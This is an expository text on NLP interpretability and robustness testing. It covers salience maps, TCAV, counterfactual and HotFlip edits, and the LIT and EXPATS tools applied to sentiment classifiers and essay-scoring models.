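Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested 16 explanation variants on hate-speech detectors, including BERT and newer models such as Qwen3. They replaced words for race, gender or religion with words for another group and recorded how much each prediction changed. They then checked whether the original words had higher salience in the examples where the change was large. Gradient-based methods generally did well when they used the norm, but much worse when they used the mean. Occlusion, which deletes a token and measures the effect, also did well, which is not very surprising since deleting an identity word is similar to replacing it. However, the scores were unreliable for choosing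 the fairest of several models, so a low average score for identity words is poor evidence that one model is fairer than another.

Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness of the mean-based versions to the need to get the direction of each token's influence right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar weakness in a different setting, where sentiment predictions were explained by 116 features inside a language model instead of by words. It used integrated gradients and SHAP, which estimates a feature's contribution by averaging its effect over many combinations of the others. When the researchers altered each feature directly, the scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effect but −0.05 with its direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. This modestly supports using the scores to decide what to investigate,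 but it doesn't support relying on their signs. A LIT user can delete or replace the words with the largest scores to see which way the prediction moves.

### Grouping the maps of many examples

One salience map can't show whether a model relies on a word regardless of context. If "not" has a high score in a single contradiction, the model may be using the word correctly in context, or it may answer "contradiction" whenever "not" appears. Reading hundreds of maps to find out would be tedious. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2022) presents a way to group them automatically, and LIT includes a basic version of this method.

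LIT turns each example into a vector with one entry for every token in the model's vocabulary. It fills in the salience scores of the example's five most salient tokens and sets the rest to zero. It then scales the vectors to the same length and groups them with k-means, a standard clustering method that sorts items into a chosen number of groups around their averages. Examples with the same salient tokens end up together, even if the texts are about different things. LIT lists the top tokens for each group.

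Ebert and colleagues first tried this on planted pairs of tokens, using gradient norm and BERT. One cluster contained all 227 planted examples and nothing else. They then took 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified as negative and divided them into five clusters. In four clusters the top tokens were words like "terrible" and "boring", but in the fifth they were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". The reviews in the fifth cluster contained ratings such as "4/10", which reveal the sentiment without requiring the model to understand the review.

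A text search found 245 reviews with ratings in the sample. The cluster contained half of them, and 98% of its members had a rating. It missed the others mostly because their five most salient tokens included at most one digit. With integrated gradients instead of gradient norm, the best cluster contained only 16% of the reviews with ratings, and only 13% of its members had one. Clustering by BERT's embeddings didn't isolate these reviews either. GEval would probably have missed the pattern, because a rating usually leads the model to the right answer. Reliance on ratings becomes a failure when a review contains a rating its author disagrees with, or when the model is used on reviews without ratings.

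On Wikipedia comments, the method exposed a fault in the data. A tight group of harmless comments all began with "redirect talk:", a template that accounts for more than 1% of the test set and does not help in judging what people write. Ebert and colleagues also checked whether the model was sensitive to the most salient tokens in toxic comments. Inserting one of the top ten into a harmless comment raised the probability of "toxic" by 41 percentage points on average, compared with 31 for words chosen by their statistical link with toxic comments. Because the ten were swear words and insults such as "idiot", this is better evidence that the scores were faithful than that the model was at fault.

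The method ignores word order, so it would group "3 out of 10" with "10 out of 3". It can't detect when a model relies on length or on a token's position, and it inherits any errors in the salience scores. A cluster is also only as informative as its top tokens. Ratings stand out among words of criticism, but the actor names from the GPT-2 experiment might look like an ordinary list of people.

### Testing for a concept

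TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) starts with an idea the user already has, such as "acting", and estimates whether it influences a label across many examples. Adebayo and colleagues found that TCAV gave fewer false alarms than salience maps. It also detected the hospital tag and the stripes when they tested for those specifically, but it did not detect the blurred background.

In PAIR's example, the user searches a set of film reviews for "acting", "actor" or "actress" and saves the results as a slice. LIT takes the embeddings of these reviews and of an equal number of random others, and trains a simple linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction in which the classifier moves from "other" to "acting" is the concept vector, v. For every example with the label under study, LIT then calculates g · v, where g is the gradient of the label's score at the example's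 embedding. A positive result means that a small step towards "acting" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of examples with a positive result:

TCAV = (number of examples with g · v > 0) / (number of examples)

For "acting" and positive sentiment, the score is about 0.9. This means the model would rate about nine in ten of these examples as more positive if they moved slightly towards the concept. The score doesn't measure how much more positive, so a tiny but consistent influence could also reach 0.9.

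Even a random group of examples produces a vector, so LIT runs a significance test. It calculates 15 scores by comparing the acting slice with different random samples, and another 15 by comparing random samples with each other. A t-test then checks whether the two sets of scores differ. If the p-value is above 0.05, LIT shows a warning instead of the score.

Passing this test means only that the slice differs from a random selection. The same acting reviews go into all 15 runs, so the test can't show whether a different set of acting reviews would give a similar score. It also can't show that acting is what matters. If reviewers tend to mention actors when praising them, the vector may point towards praise, which would raise the positive score. A user could check for this by building the slice from equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews that mention acting.

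LIT can also compare a concept with a second slice, for example reviews that mention acting with reviews that mention music. Ideally, each has about 100 examples, enough for 15 runs on separate subsets. With fewer, LIT tries several subset sizes and returns one that gives a significant result, which makes false positives more likely. If it tried five sizes and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 23% instead of 5%. With very few examples, LIT does a single run without a significance test and displays a notice that there was no test. Three examples are enough to get a score, but PAIR recommend adding more, and mention that about 15 have been sufficient for images.

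## Changing the input to test an explanation

If a salience map highlights "not" in a film review, deleting the word should change the model's prediction. The edited review is a counterfactual, a copy of an input altered to see how the model's output changes.

Many researchers use the term more narrowly, for the smallest edit that gives a different output. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, write this as

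x′ = arg min d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where x is the original text, f is the model and d is a distance between texts, such as the number of characters that differ. The wider meaning suits debugging better, because an edit that leaves the output alone can be just as informative as one that changes it.

An adversarial attack is an edit designed to make the model go wrong while the correct answer stays the same. In *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto changed a news classifier's prediction from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%. Other counterfactuals should change the output, such as changing "this was a good movie" to "this was a bad movie". A paraphrase keeps the meaning, even if the output changes, and becomes an attack only if someone searches through many paraphrases for one that the model gets wrong.

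### What should happen after an edit

An edit is a proper test only if the user decides beforehand whether the output should change and in which direction. Replacing "film" with "movie" shouldn't affect the model's verdict on a review, apart from small shifts in probability. If the verdict does change, the model is sensitive to an irrelevant difference in wording. Replacing "good" with "bad" should make the verdict less favourable, and if nothing changes, the model is failing to use relevant information.

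Both kinds of test are needed. A model that calls every review positive will pass every test that requires the output to stay the same, and a model that overreacts to every edit may pass many tests that require a change.

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) applies both kinds of edit to test programs that review scientific papers. Some edits, such as changing American spelling to British, don't affect a paper's soundness. Others damage the reasoning, for example by altering a finding or conclusion, and a good reviewer should react only to these. Annotators judged 88% of the edits to the reasoning correct, so roughly one in eight may not have been a fair test. They disagreed most often about edited conclusions, partly because it was unclear whether inserting a word like "significant" made a statistical claim.

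### Editing by hand and with generators

In LIT, the user changes the text of an example in the datapoint editor and clicks "Add and Compare". LIT adds the edited copy to the dataset, pins the original for comparison, and records the link between the two. After making 30 edits, a user can step through the 30 pairs instead of searching for each original in the data table.

Generators produce the copies automatically:

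| Generator | What it returns | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambler | The same words in random order | The text |
| Word replacer | A copy with a chosen substitution, such as "great" to "terrible" | The text and a list of substitutions |
| Back-translation | A paraphrase, made by translating the text into another language and back | A translation system |
| Nearest-neighbour retrieval | Existing examples with similar embeddings | Embeddings and an index of examples |
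| HotFlip | A copy with a few tokens replaced so that the prediction changes | Token gradients and the model's whole embedding table |
| Ablation Flip | A copy with some tokens missing so that the prediction changes | A probability or score from the model |

Tenney and colleagues list back-translation and retrieval among LIT's generators. Google PAIR's current documentation lists only the other four generators as ready-made, though it mentions that a plug-in could do back-translation.

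The scrambler shows whether word order matters. A classifier that makes the same prediction on a scrambled review probably relies on individual words, at least for that review. But the correct label for a scrambled sentence is hard to determine, so a changed prediction is not clearly an error.

With the word replacer, whether the score should rise or fall depends on the context. Changing "great" to "terrible" should lower the score of "a great film" but raise that of "not a great film", and it turns "a great deal of charm" into nonsense. Back-translation can test whether the output stays the same when the wording changes, provided the translation keeps the meaning. If the translation drops a "not", the output should change. Retrieval, the method used in the cricket summary case, finds existing examples instead of editing the input, and these differ from the original in many ways at once.

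### HotFlip and Ablation Flip

Trying every possible replacement would be slow. A review of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 give 600,000 ways to replace one token, each requiring a run of the model. HotFlip uses gradients to estimate the effect of all these replacements at once:

1. Run the model and calculate the loss, which is low when the model gives the current label a high probability. Calculate the gradient gᵢ of the loss with respect to each token's embedding eᵢ.
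2. For every position i and every token w in the vocabulary, estimate how much the replacement would raise the loss: (e_w − eᵢ) · gᵢ.
3. Make the replacement with the highest estimate and run the model on the new text.
4. If the prediction is still the same, repeat from the new text until it changes or the number of replacements reaches a limit.

For example, suppose "good" has the embedding (2, 1) and its gradient is (−0.5, 0.2). Replacing it with "decent", at (1, 1), would raise the loss by an estimated 0.5, and replacing it with "bad", at (−1, 1), would raise it by an estimated 1.5, so HotFlip would try "bad" first. The method needs the whole embedding table because it compares the current token with every possible replacement. AllenNLP's *hotflip* component also takes its candidates from the model's embedding table.

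The estimate assumes that the gradient is constant between the two embeddings. It often isn't, so only the new run in step 3 shows whether the prediction has changed. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that beam search, which keeps several promising partial edits at each step and extends them all, worked better than always taking the single best replacement.

HotFlip was designed to replace characters. It fooled a news classifier that read text letter by letter more than 90% of the time, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. Replacing whole words is much more likely to change the meaning, so for a film-review classifier the HotFlip paper required the old and new words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and left very common words alone. Under these rules, HotFlip could change the classifier's answer on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified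 correctly. One was a negative review in which "good" became "terrific". LIT's documentation mentions no such rules, so users should expect edits like "good" to "bad" and check whether the correct label has changed too.

Ablation Flip removes tokens instead of replacing them:

1. Drop a selection of tokens from the text.
2. Run the model on the rest.
3. Return the shortened text if the prediction has changed.

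Testing an explanation by changing the input needs no gradients, so it also works with a random forest or a remote model that returns probabilities. Deleting tokens from a 10-token text can produce 1,022 shorter versions that keep at least one token. That number roughly doubles with each extra token, so no search can try every shortened version of a long text.

### Two edits to the gangster-film review

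The classifier that Tenney and colleagues tested correctly labelled all 56 reviews containing "not", but that alone doesn't show that it handles negation correctly. If most of those reviews were negative, a model that associated "not" with negative reviews would also do well, and the other words in a review may be enough to classify it.

They therefore edited the negative review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." Removing "not" made the model's prediction strongly positive. Replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive, which fits the faint praise of "not the worst".

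| | "ultimate" | "worst" |
|---|---|---|
| With "not" | Negative | Mildly positive |
| Without "not" | Strongly positive | Not reported |

These results show that "not" doesn't always make this model's prediction negative. They also make it unlikely that the model adds up a fixed score for each word. Let n, u and w be the scores of "not", "ultimate" and "worst", let c be the total for the other words, and let a total above zero mean "positive". The model classified the original review as negative, so c + n + u < 0, and the version with "worst" as positive, so c + n + w > 0. Then w > u, which would make "worst" a more favourable word than "ultimate".

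The missing fourth version, "It's the worst depression-era gangster movie", would strengthen the case if the model classified it as negative. That would mean c + w < 0. The version with "ultimate" but without "not" gives c + u > 0, so w would have to be smaller than u, which contradicts the earlier result. No set of fixed word scores could then produce all four predictions, so the effect of "not" would have to depend on the other words.

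Even this would apply to only one sentence. "Not the worst" is a common phrase, and the model may have learned it as a unit without being able to handle "hardly the worst" or a "not" that comes ten words before the opinion it reverses. When a model passes all n tests, the lower end of the Wilson interval for its pass rate is n/(n + z²). For two tests out of two that is 34%, and for 50 out of 50 it is 93%. The formula assumes a random sample, but Tenney and colleagues picked this sentence and its edits by hand.

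A systematic test would start with perhaps 50 sentences, each written in all four versions. It would vary the negating word ("never", "hardly", "fails to"), its distance from the opinion and the opinion itself. It would also include cases where "not" does not reverse the opinion, such as "not only funny but moving". The results should list each type of negation separately, because an overall pass rate of 95% could hide a complete failure on "hardly". The user can do this in LIT by adding a column for the type and slicing by it.

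### Does a changed output show what the model relied on?

The usual argument from an edit to an explanation has three premises:

1. The edit changed only the word in question.
2. The edited text is still the kind of text the model normally handles.
3. The output changed more than it would after a similar edit to some other word.

If all three are true, the word affected the model's output for this text. To conclude that the model is at fault, the user also has to know that the output should have stayed the same or moved the other way.

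Changing only one thing in an input is hard. Deleting "not" also shortens the sentence and moves every later word. Changing a loan applicant's job from "nurse" to "surgeon" implies a higher income, so a different decision may be due to the income rather than the job. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a language model to write the edits and tries to limit this problem by prompting it to change one concept, keep all the others the same and point out any contradictions in the result. Checking for contradictions would still miss the change in implied income, because a surgeon earning more than a nurse is not a contradiction.

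An unnatural edit may change the output because the model wasn't trained on such text. Deleting "movie" from the gangster review leaves "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster", which is grammatical but describes a person rather than a movie. Several natural replacements are better evidence than one deletion, and edits to unimportant words provide a baseline for how much the output changes.

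An edit can also change the correct answer. The model's prediction for the gangster review should depend on "not", so the flip is good evidence that the model relies on that word, but it isn't evidence of a fault.

The reverse argument, that the model doesn't rely on a word because deleting it changed nothing, is even weaker. In "a terrible, boring film", either adjective may be enough for the model to classify the review as negative. Deleting one at a time would then suggest that neither matters, even though deleting both would change the output.

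### How often automatic edits go wrong

Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, measured how common these problems are. They ran four programs that replace words, including CheckList, on reviews, pairs of questions and textual entailment examples. The programs produced 8,000 test cases, each with the original text's label. BERT models' answers differed from that label in 3,262 cases, which the programs reported as errors.

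The researchers then asked three crowd workers to judge each of 500 reported errors. In 44% of cases, the majority chose a different label from the one the program had kept, so the error was a false alarm. The edit had failed to preserve the meaning in 71% of cases, and 57% of the texts were unnatural. Only 15% of the texts had neither problem. In one, the program had changed "frustrating" to "sparkling" in "Ultimately this is a frustrating patchwork" but kept the negative label. In a question about leaving an iPhone plugged in, it had changed "100% charged" to "100% indicted".

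Huang and colleagues got the 44% from a sample of only those cases where the model had disagreed with the label. A change of meaning makes such a disagreement more likely, so the full set of 8,000 probably contained a smaller share of wrong labels. The workers also seem to have labelled only the edited texts, so some of the original labels may have been wrong before the edits. Still, someone who uses these programs to look for faults will mostly read the reported errors, and nearly half of those were false alarms.

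AEON, the filter that Huang and colleagues built, gives each edited text two scores. The similarity score compares the embeddings of the original and edited texts. It also compares the embeddings of a few tokens around each change, because one changed word hardly affects the average of a long text. For the naturalness score, AEON hides each token in turn and checks the probability BERT assigns to it in that position. The score combines the average probability with the lowest one, so a single odd word can lower it.

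Filtering with AEON reduced the share of false alarms among the reported errors from 44% to 26%, which saves a lot of reading. Average ratings for preserved meaning rose from 2.6 to 3.4 out of 5, and for naturalness from 2.9 to 3.3. A user who edits 20 reviews by hand can avoid most false alarms by writing the correct label next to each edit.

### Edits written by language models

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing* (2020) reports automatic edits to IMDB reviews that were similar in size and fluency to human ones. Researchers now often ask a general-purpose language model to write the edits, and some ask the model to explain its own answers by writing such edits. They measure how much of the text had to change and the edits' validity, which is the share that produce the intended change in the output.

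Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On short film reviews, between 42% and 99% of the models' edits were valid, but the valid ones changed 42% to 80% of the text on average. Edits that large can't show which word mattered. On school maths problems, where the model had to change the question to get a given new answer, fewer than 10% of the edits were valid for six of the seven models. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B had to make the answer 25, but it wrote a problem whose correct answer was 22 and then answered 26.

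The earlier conversation also affected the results. When its original answer and the request for an edit were still in the conversation, one Mistral model gave the intended answer to 86% of its revised maths problems. When they were removed, it gave the intended answer to none, presumably because it no longer had the target number. The edited text should therefore go to the model in a new conversation.

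*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes people and houses by two to four facts, such as age and education. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, classified every possible combination, so the researchers could calculate the smallest edit that would change a model's answer. When the models could change as much as they liked, 97% of their edits on the income data changed the answer on average, but most edits were much larger than necessary. Asked to push a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the data, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. When the models were asked for the smallest possible edit, the success rate on the income data fell to 36% because they changed too little to get a different answer.

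When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, 91% of the invalid edits remained invalid under every wording, so unstable answers don't explain these failures.

Kalyvas and colleagues are more optimistic about large models. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on longer film reviews and textual entailment, always asking for minimal edits. On the reviews, Llama's average validity rose from 4% at 1 billion parameters to 89% at 70 billion. Across all the tests, each doubling in size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues, however, saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its results.

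The difference may come from the tasks. Changing a review's verdict takes little precision, since replacing "dull" with "engaging" can do it, whereas finding the exact age at which a model's income prediction changes requires knowing where the threshold is. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured only how similar the texts were, because nobody can calculate the smallest successful edit to a film review. Their results support using large models to write edits that work, but don't show that those edits are as small as possible.

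They also asked the model to name the important words first and then change only those. The edits usually became smaller and overlapped more with the words people had marked as evidence, so a user judging by appearance would have preferred them. But overall they changed the prediction less often, which made them less faithful explanations.

The other approach is to have one model edit the input to another. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model tries repeatedly to change a BERT classifier's prediction. After each failure it gets feedback, such as the classifier's confidence, a list of salient words or its own written criticism, and it stops as soon as an edit works. The table compares one attempt by Llama 3.3 70B with repeated attempts using written criticism. Similarity is measured between the embeddings of the original and edited texts, with a maximum of 1.

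| Data | One attempt: predictions changed / similarity | Repeated attempts: predictions changed / similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92% / 0.87 | 99.6% / 0.90 |
| News topics | 42% / 0.71 | 90% / 0.53 |
| Entailment, editing the premise | 40% / 0.90 | 57% / 0.82 |
| Entailment, editing the hypothesis | 53% / 0.93 | 68% / 0.86 |

Most of the extra successes on news came with much larger edits. The percentages also measure only how often BERT changed its answer, not whether a person would agree with the new one.

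In one control experiment with a smaller generator, OLMo 2 7B, Wang and colleagues replaced the list of salient words with random words from the text. When the generator edited the premise, its edits changed the prediction in 67% of cases with random words, compared with 56% to 62% for the four salience methods. On news topics, random words reached 79%, and only one salience method did better, at 80%. The generator often rewrote whole sentences instead of keeping to the listed words, so these results don't prove that the salience scores were wrong, but they do show that a successful edit is poor evidence for the salience map that suggested it. To test a map, the user has to change only the highlighted words, then change the same number of random words and see whether the prediction flips less often.

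## EXPATS and the inspection of essay-scoring models

An essay-scoring model returns a mark, so an edited input usually moves its output a little instead of flipping a label. Manabe and Hagiwara treat essay scoring as one case of a general task:

y = f(x, c)

Here x is the text, c is an optional context, such as the essay question (usually called the prompt), and y is the quality that the model f predicts. The prediction y can be a continuous number, a grade on an ordered scale or a class such as low, medium or high.

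University places and visas can depend on essay marks, so the people who run a test need to know what affects those marks. Close agreement with human examiners doesn't show this, because examiners tend to give longer essays higher marks, and a model that mostly measures length can agree with them fairly well. Candidates who find out can pad their essays. In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) cite reports that students in Utah got lower scores for using words relevant to the question and higher scores for unrelated content.

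Some test providers limit what an opaque model can do. The Duolingo English Test divides writing ability into parts, and a language model can influence the final score only through the part it rates. The test's developers chose this design because, they say, scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability" (quoted in Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026, *Inside the Scorer*).

### From a configuration file to a model in LIT

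The core of EXPATS is the profiler, a wrapper around a model that takes a text and returns a score. One built-in profiler measures properties of the text and feeds them to a standard algorithm from scikit-learn, a Python library for traditional machine learning. The available measurements are the number of tokens, their average length, how common the words are according to an external dictionary, and an embedding of the whole document. The other trains a transformer such as BERT, pretrained on large amounts of text, to score texts directly. Users can add their own profilers and measurements.

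Dataset readers load the texts and marks from tab-separated files. The objective determines what training minimises, for example the squared error of a numerical mark. The metrics include accuracy, F1 and correlation. A model may predict 3.4 on a scale of whole grades, so a converter sorts continuous predictions into grades, or turns grades into numbers. The same metrics then work for models that predict numbers and models that predict grades. The unconverted score is more useful for testing how edits to a text affect its mark, because rounding can hide the effect. If correcting a spelling mistake moves a prediction from 2.6 to 3.4, both scores round to 3.

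The user sets all this in a configuration file. This is Manabe and Hagiwara's example for BERT, with explanatory comments added after the # signs:

```
task: regression               # predict a number
profiler:
  type: TransformerRegressor   # build on a pretrained transformer
  params:
    trainer:
      gpus: 1                  # use one graphics processor
      max_epochs: 30           # go through the essays up to 30 times
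    network:
      output_normalized: true
      pretrained_model_name_or_path: bert-base-uncased  # start from this BERT
      lr: 4e-5                 # learning rate, the size of each adjustment
    data_loader:
      batch_size: 8            # read eight essays at a time
dataset:
  type: asap-aes               # a collection of school essays
  params:
    path: /path/to/training_tsv_file
```

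The example in Octanove's README allows up to 80 passes through the essays instead of 30, so users who copy it may get different results.

Four commands do the work:

- `expats train` trains the model and saves it with its configuration.
- `expats evaluate` computes the chosen metrics.
- `expats predict` scores new texts.
- `expats interpret` starts a LIT server with the trained model.

The last command connects the model to LIT's spec system, so the user doesn't have to write connecting code. For BERT, LIT receives the tokens and gradients it needs for a salience map, which colours individual words. Such a map would explain a random forest poorly if the forest uses only totals and averages for the whole essay.

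### Quadratic weighted kappa

The usual metric for essay scoring is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It compares the squared differences between two sets of marks with the differences that would arise if someone paired the marks at random. For n essays with human marks hᵢ and model marks mᵢ,

QWK = 1 − [(1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ − mᵢ)²] / [(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (hᵢ − mⱼ)²].

Suppose examiners give four essays 1, 2, 2 and 3, and a model gives them 1, 2, 3 and 3. The model is wrong only on the third essay, by one point, so the average squared difference is 0.25. Pairing every human mark with every model mark gives 16 squared differences that add up to 20, an average of 1.25. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.8. If the model gave the same four marks in the order 3, 2, 1 and 3, two would match the examiners' marks, but the average squared difference would be 1.25 and QWK would be 0.

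Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements as equally bad, so it can be much lower than QWK when most disagreements are small. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) studied 27,683 essays from a French exam with six levels. Two examiners gave the same level to about half of the essays and were one level apart on nearly all the rest. Their ordinary kappa was 0.40, and their QWK was 0.83.

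### Random forest against BERT on school essays

Manabe and Hagiwara's first case study uses ASAP, a standard collection of 12,978 school essays on eight prompts. They trained one model of each type per prompt, using 80% of the essays for training and 20% for testing. Neither type takes the prompt as input, since each model is trained and tested on essays that share the same prompt.

The random forest has 100 trees, each at most five levels deep, and uses three measurements: the number of tokens, their average length and how common they are. None of them captures grammar or argument. BERT takes the text itself as input. The last column of the table gives the agreement between two examiners, which Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) calculated on samples of about 150 essays per prompt in *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*.

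| Prompt | Type | Average words | Random forest QWK | BERT QWK | Two examiners' QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argument | 350 | **0.552** | 0.523 | 0.73 |
| 2 | Argument | 350 | **0.608** | 0.598 | 0.83 |
| 3 | Reading comprehension | 150 | **0.723** | 0.680 | 0.79 |
| 4 | Reading comprehension | 150 | 0.665 | **0.787** | 0.85 |
| 5 | Reading comprehension | 150 | 0.799 | **0.805** | 0.74 |
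| 6 | Reading comprehension | 150 | 0.614 | **0.790** | 0.74 |
| 7 | Narrative | 250 | 0.242 | **0.432** | 0.77 |
| 8 | Narrative | 650 | 0.303 | **0.516** | 0.69 |

Manabe and Hagiwara write that BERT is better overall, and its average is higher (0.641 against 0.563). But the random forest does better on the first three prompts. Most test sets contain about 350 essays, and the paper gives only one result per model and prompt, so the smallest gaps, 0.006 and 0.010, are weak evidence of a real difference. BERT's leads on prompts 4, 6, 7 and 8 are much larger, between 0.12 and 0.21.

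The forest probably does well because it relies on essay length. Nguyen and colleagues got an average QWK of 0.523 on their sample from length alone, after fitting the lengths to each prompt's scale. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) reports that human marks in the newer ASAP 2.0 collection correlate with length at 0.73, while the median correlation for 18 language models not trained on the marks is 0.42. The forest is easy to interpret, but its apparent reliance on length is a good reason not to use it alone in an admission test.

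This version of BERT is also fairly weak. A BERT scorer that Singla and colleagues built for the same collection averaged 0.74, and two specialised models averaged 0.76 and 0.78. One possible cause is BERT's input limit of 512 tokens, which presumably cut off the end of many essays on prompt 8. The limit can't explain the low score on prompt 7, where essays average only 250 words.

### Chinese reading passages at six levels

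For the second case study, Manabe and Hagiwara collected a balanced number of passages from sample papers for each of the six levels of HSK, a Chinese proficiency test. They had to replace only the tokenizer, the word-frequency table and the BERT model with Chinese versions.

| Metric | Random forest | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.398 | 0.584 |
| F1 | 0.251 | 0.468 |
| QWK | 0.463 | 0.755 |
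| Correlation | 0.482 | 0.762 |

BERT is clearly better, and guessing among the six levels would get about 17% right. The F1 values must be averages over the levels, because the other common version of F1 equals accuracy when each text has one label. The forest's F1 is far below its accuracy, so the forest probably gets some levels almost entirely wrong. A confusion matrix in LIT would show which ones. Manabe and Hagiwara don't give the number of passages or report any salience maps for this task. Every passage comes from a language test, so the results don't show how well BERT would judge a news article or a novel.

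### Do highlighted typos show reasonable marking?

Manabe and Hagiwara opened the English BERT model in LIT and looked at gradient salience maps. Misspelt tokens such as "ting" stood out in a low-scoring essay, as did infrequent words such as "predators" in high-scoring essays. They concluded that the model is making "reasonable decisions".

A simpler explanation is that typos and unusual words are both rare, and BERT's gradients may be larger for rare tokens whatever mark the essay gets. Ruling this out would require measuring how salient typos are in good essays and how salient correctly spelt rare words are in poor ones. Manabe and Hagiwara print one map and give no counts. If it is a gradient-norm map, it also can't show whether "ting" raised or lowered the mark.

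Singla and colleagues got different results when they applied integrated gradients to their own BERT scorer. The method attributed most of the score to BERT's delimiter tokens and to common words such as "the" and "to". "Caps" was also a top token, probably because ASAP replaces capitalised names with placeholders to protect the writers' privacy. Singla and colleagues used an all-zero baseline, and that version of integrated gradients did badly with BERT in the planted-shortcut tests, so their maps don't refute the EXPATS maps.

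Editing essays and measuring how their marks change is a better test. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, edited essays from the TOEFL exam and from ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by school students learning English. The table shows the average effect of the edits on BERT's marks, which are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Edit | TOEFL | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the errors | +1.03 | +0.84 |
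| Misspell 30% of the words in half the sentences | −0.92 | −0.57 |
| Swap 30% of the words in half the sentences | −1.26 | −0.57 |
| Use richer vocabulary and more complex sentences | +0.42 | +0.31 |
| Use simpler vocabulary and sentences | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| Shuffle all the sentences | −0.01 | −0.02 |

These results support part of the EXPATS inference. Misspellings lower marks, and richer language usually raises them, although DeBERTa, a related model, gave marks 0.08 lower for richer language on ELLIPSE. The evidence on rare words is weaker because the edit that enriched the language also changed the sentence structure. The spelling edit damaged about 15% of the words, far more than a few typos would.

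In the last row, BERT's scores hardly changed when an essay's sentences were put in random order, which an examiner would penalise. A salience map of single tokens could not have revealed this. GPT-4, given no example essays, was more sensitive to the shuffling and took 0.29 points off the TOEFL essays, but it agreed less with examiners, with a QWK of 0.38 compared with BERT's 0.74.

EXPATS users can run similar tests in LIT. They can change "ting" to "thing", or "predators" to "hunters", and compare the effect with that of editing other words. LIT's scrambler shuffles words, so users would need a small new generator to shuffle whole sentences.

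### Slices and fairness between groups of writers

A model can have a good overall QWK and still score essays at one level badly. The best French model in the study by Wilkens and colleagues reached a QWK of 0.89, but it placed only about 40% of the highest-level essays correctly and put about 56% one level too low. Slicing the results by level would show this problem.

But QWK is a poor metric for comparing slices because it depends on how widely the marks vary. In the example with four essays, an average squared error of 0.25 gave a QWK of 0.8. In a slice with more uniform marks, random pairing might give an average squared error of only 0.5, and the same model error of 0.25 would then give a QWK of 0.5. If all the essays in a slice have the same human mark, QWK can't rise above 0. It's safer to compare slices by average squared error and average signed error, which shows whether the model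 is too harsh or too generous.

Manabe and Hagiwara define a fair scoring system as one whose score differences come only from the skills it should measure, and not from factors such as gender or native language. They suggest adding fairness checks to EXPATS or LIT. Wilkens and colleagues use three such checks:

- Overall score accuracy compares the squared errors for different groups.
- Overall score difference compares how far the model's marks are above or below the human marks in each group.
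- Conditional score difference makes this comparison between writers of equal ability, as measured by their human marks.

The second and third checks can disagree. Suppose a model gives 2.5 to every essay that deserves a 2 and 3.5 to every essay that deserves a 4. A group with mostly 2s will look favoured overall, although the model gives equally good essays the same score. For a test with a pass mark, *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) describes another standard, equalized odds, which requires the model to pass the same share of deserving candidates in each group, and the same share of undeserving ones.

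ASAP doesn't include the writers' first languages, so a user can't group the essays by first language. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) instead uses TOEFL essays, with 1,100 from each of 11 language groups. Developers who want a ready-made statistical report can use the *Rater Scoring Modeling Tool (RSMTool)*, a Python package for evaluating scoring models. All of these checks use the human marks as the standard, so they can't detect bias that the model has learned from the examiners.

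### Newer ways to explain a mark

EXPATS seems to have had little influence on later research, and studies that use it are hard to find. Besides EASE, its predecessors include ESCRITO, which Zesch and Horbach presented in 2018. ESCRITO is a toolkit for scoring student writing, with separate modes for teachers and researchers.

One recent approach combines the two kinds of model that EXPATS offers. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, trained DeBERTa models to mark school essays on three prompts, separately for Expression and for Conventions, which covers grammar, mechanics and usage. They then trained random forests to predict DeBERTa's marks from 61 measurements of each text. Before interpreting the forests, they tested them on unseen essays and found that the forests reproduced 81% to 95% of the variation in DeBERTa's marks. An EXPATS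 user could try the same by replacing the human marks in the training file with BERT's predictions.

The most important measurement for all six models was "cohesion strength", which combines the overlap in vocabulary between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences, so it partly measures length. Measurements of grammar and mechanics mattered little, even in scoring Conventions. Measurements that matched the marking criteria made up only 12% to 18% of the top 15 measurements' total importance for Conventions, compared with 90% to 95% for Expression.

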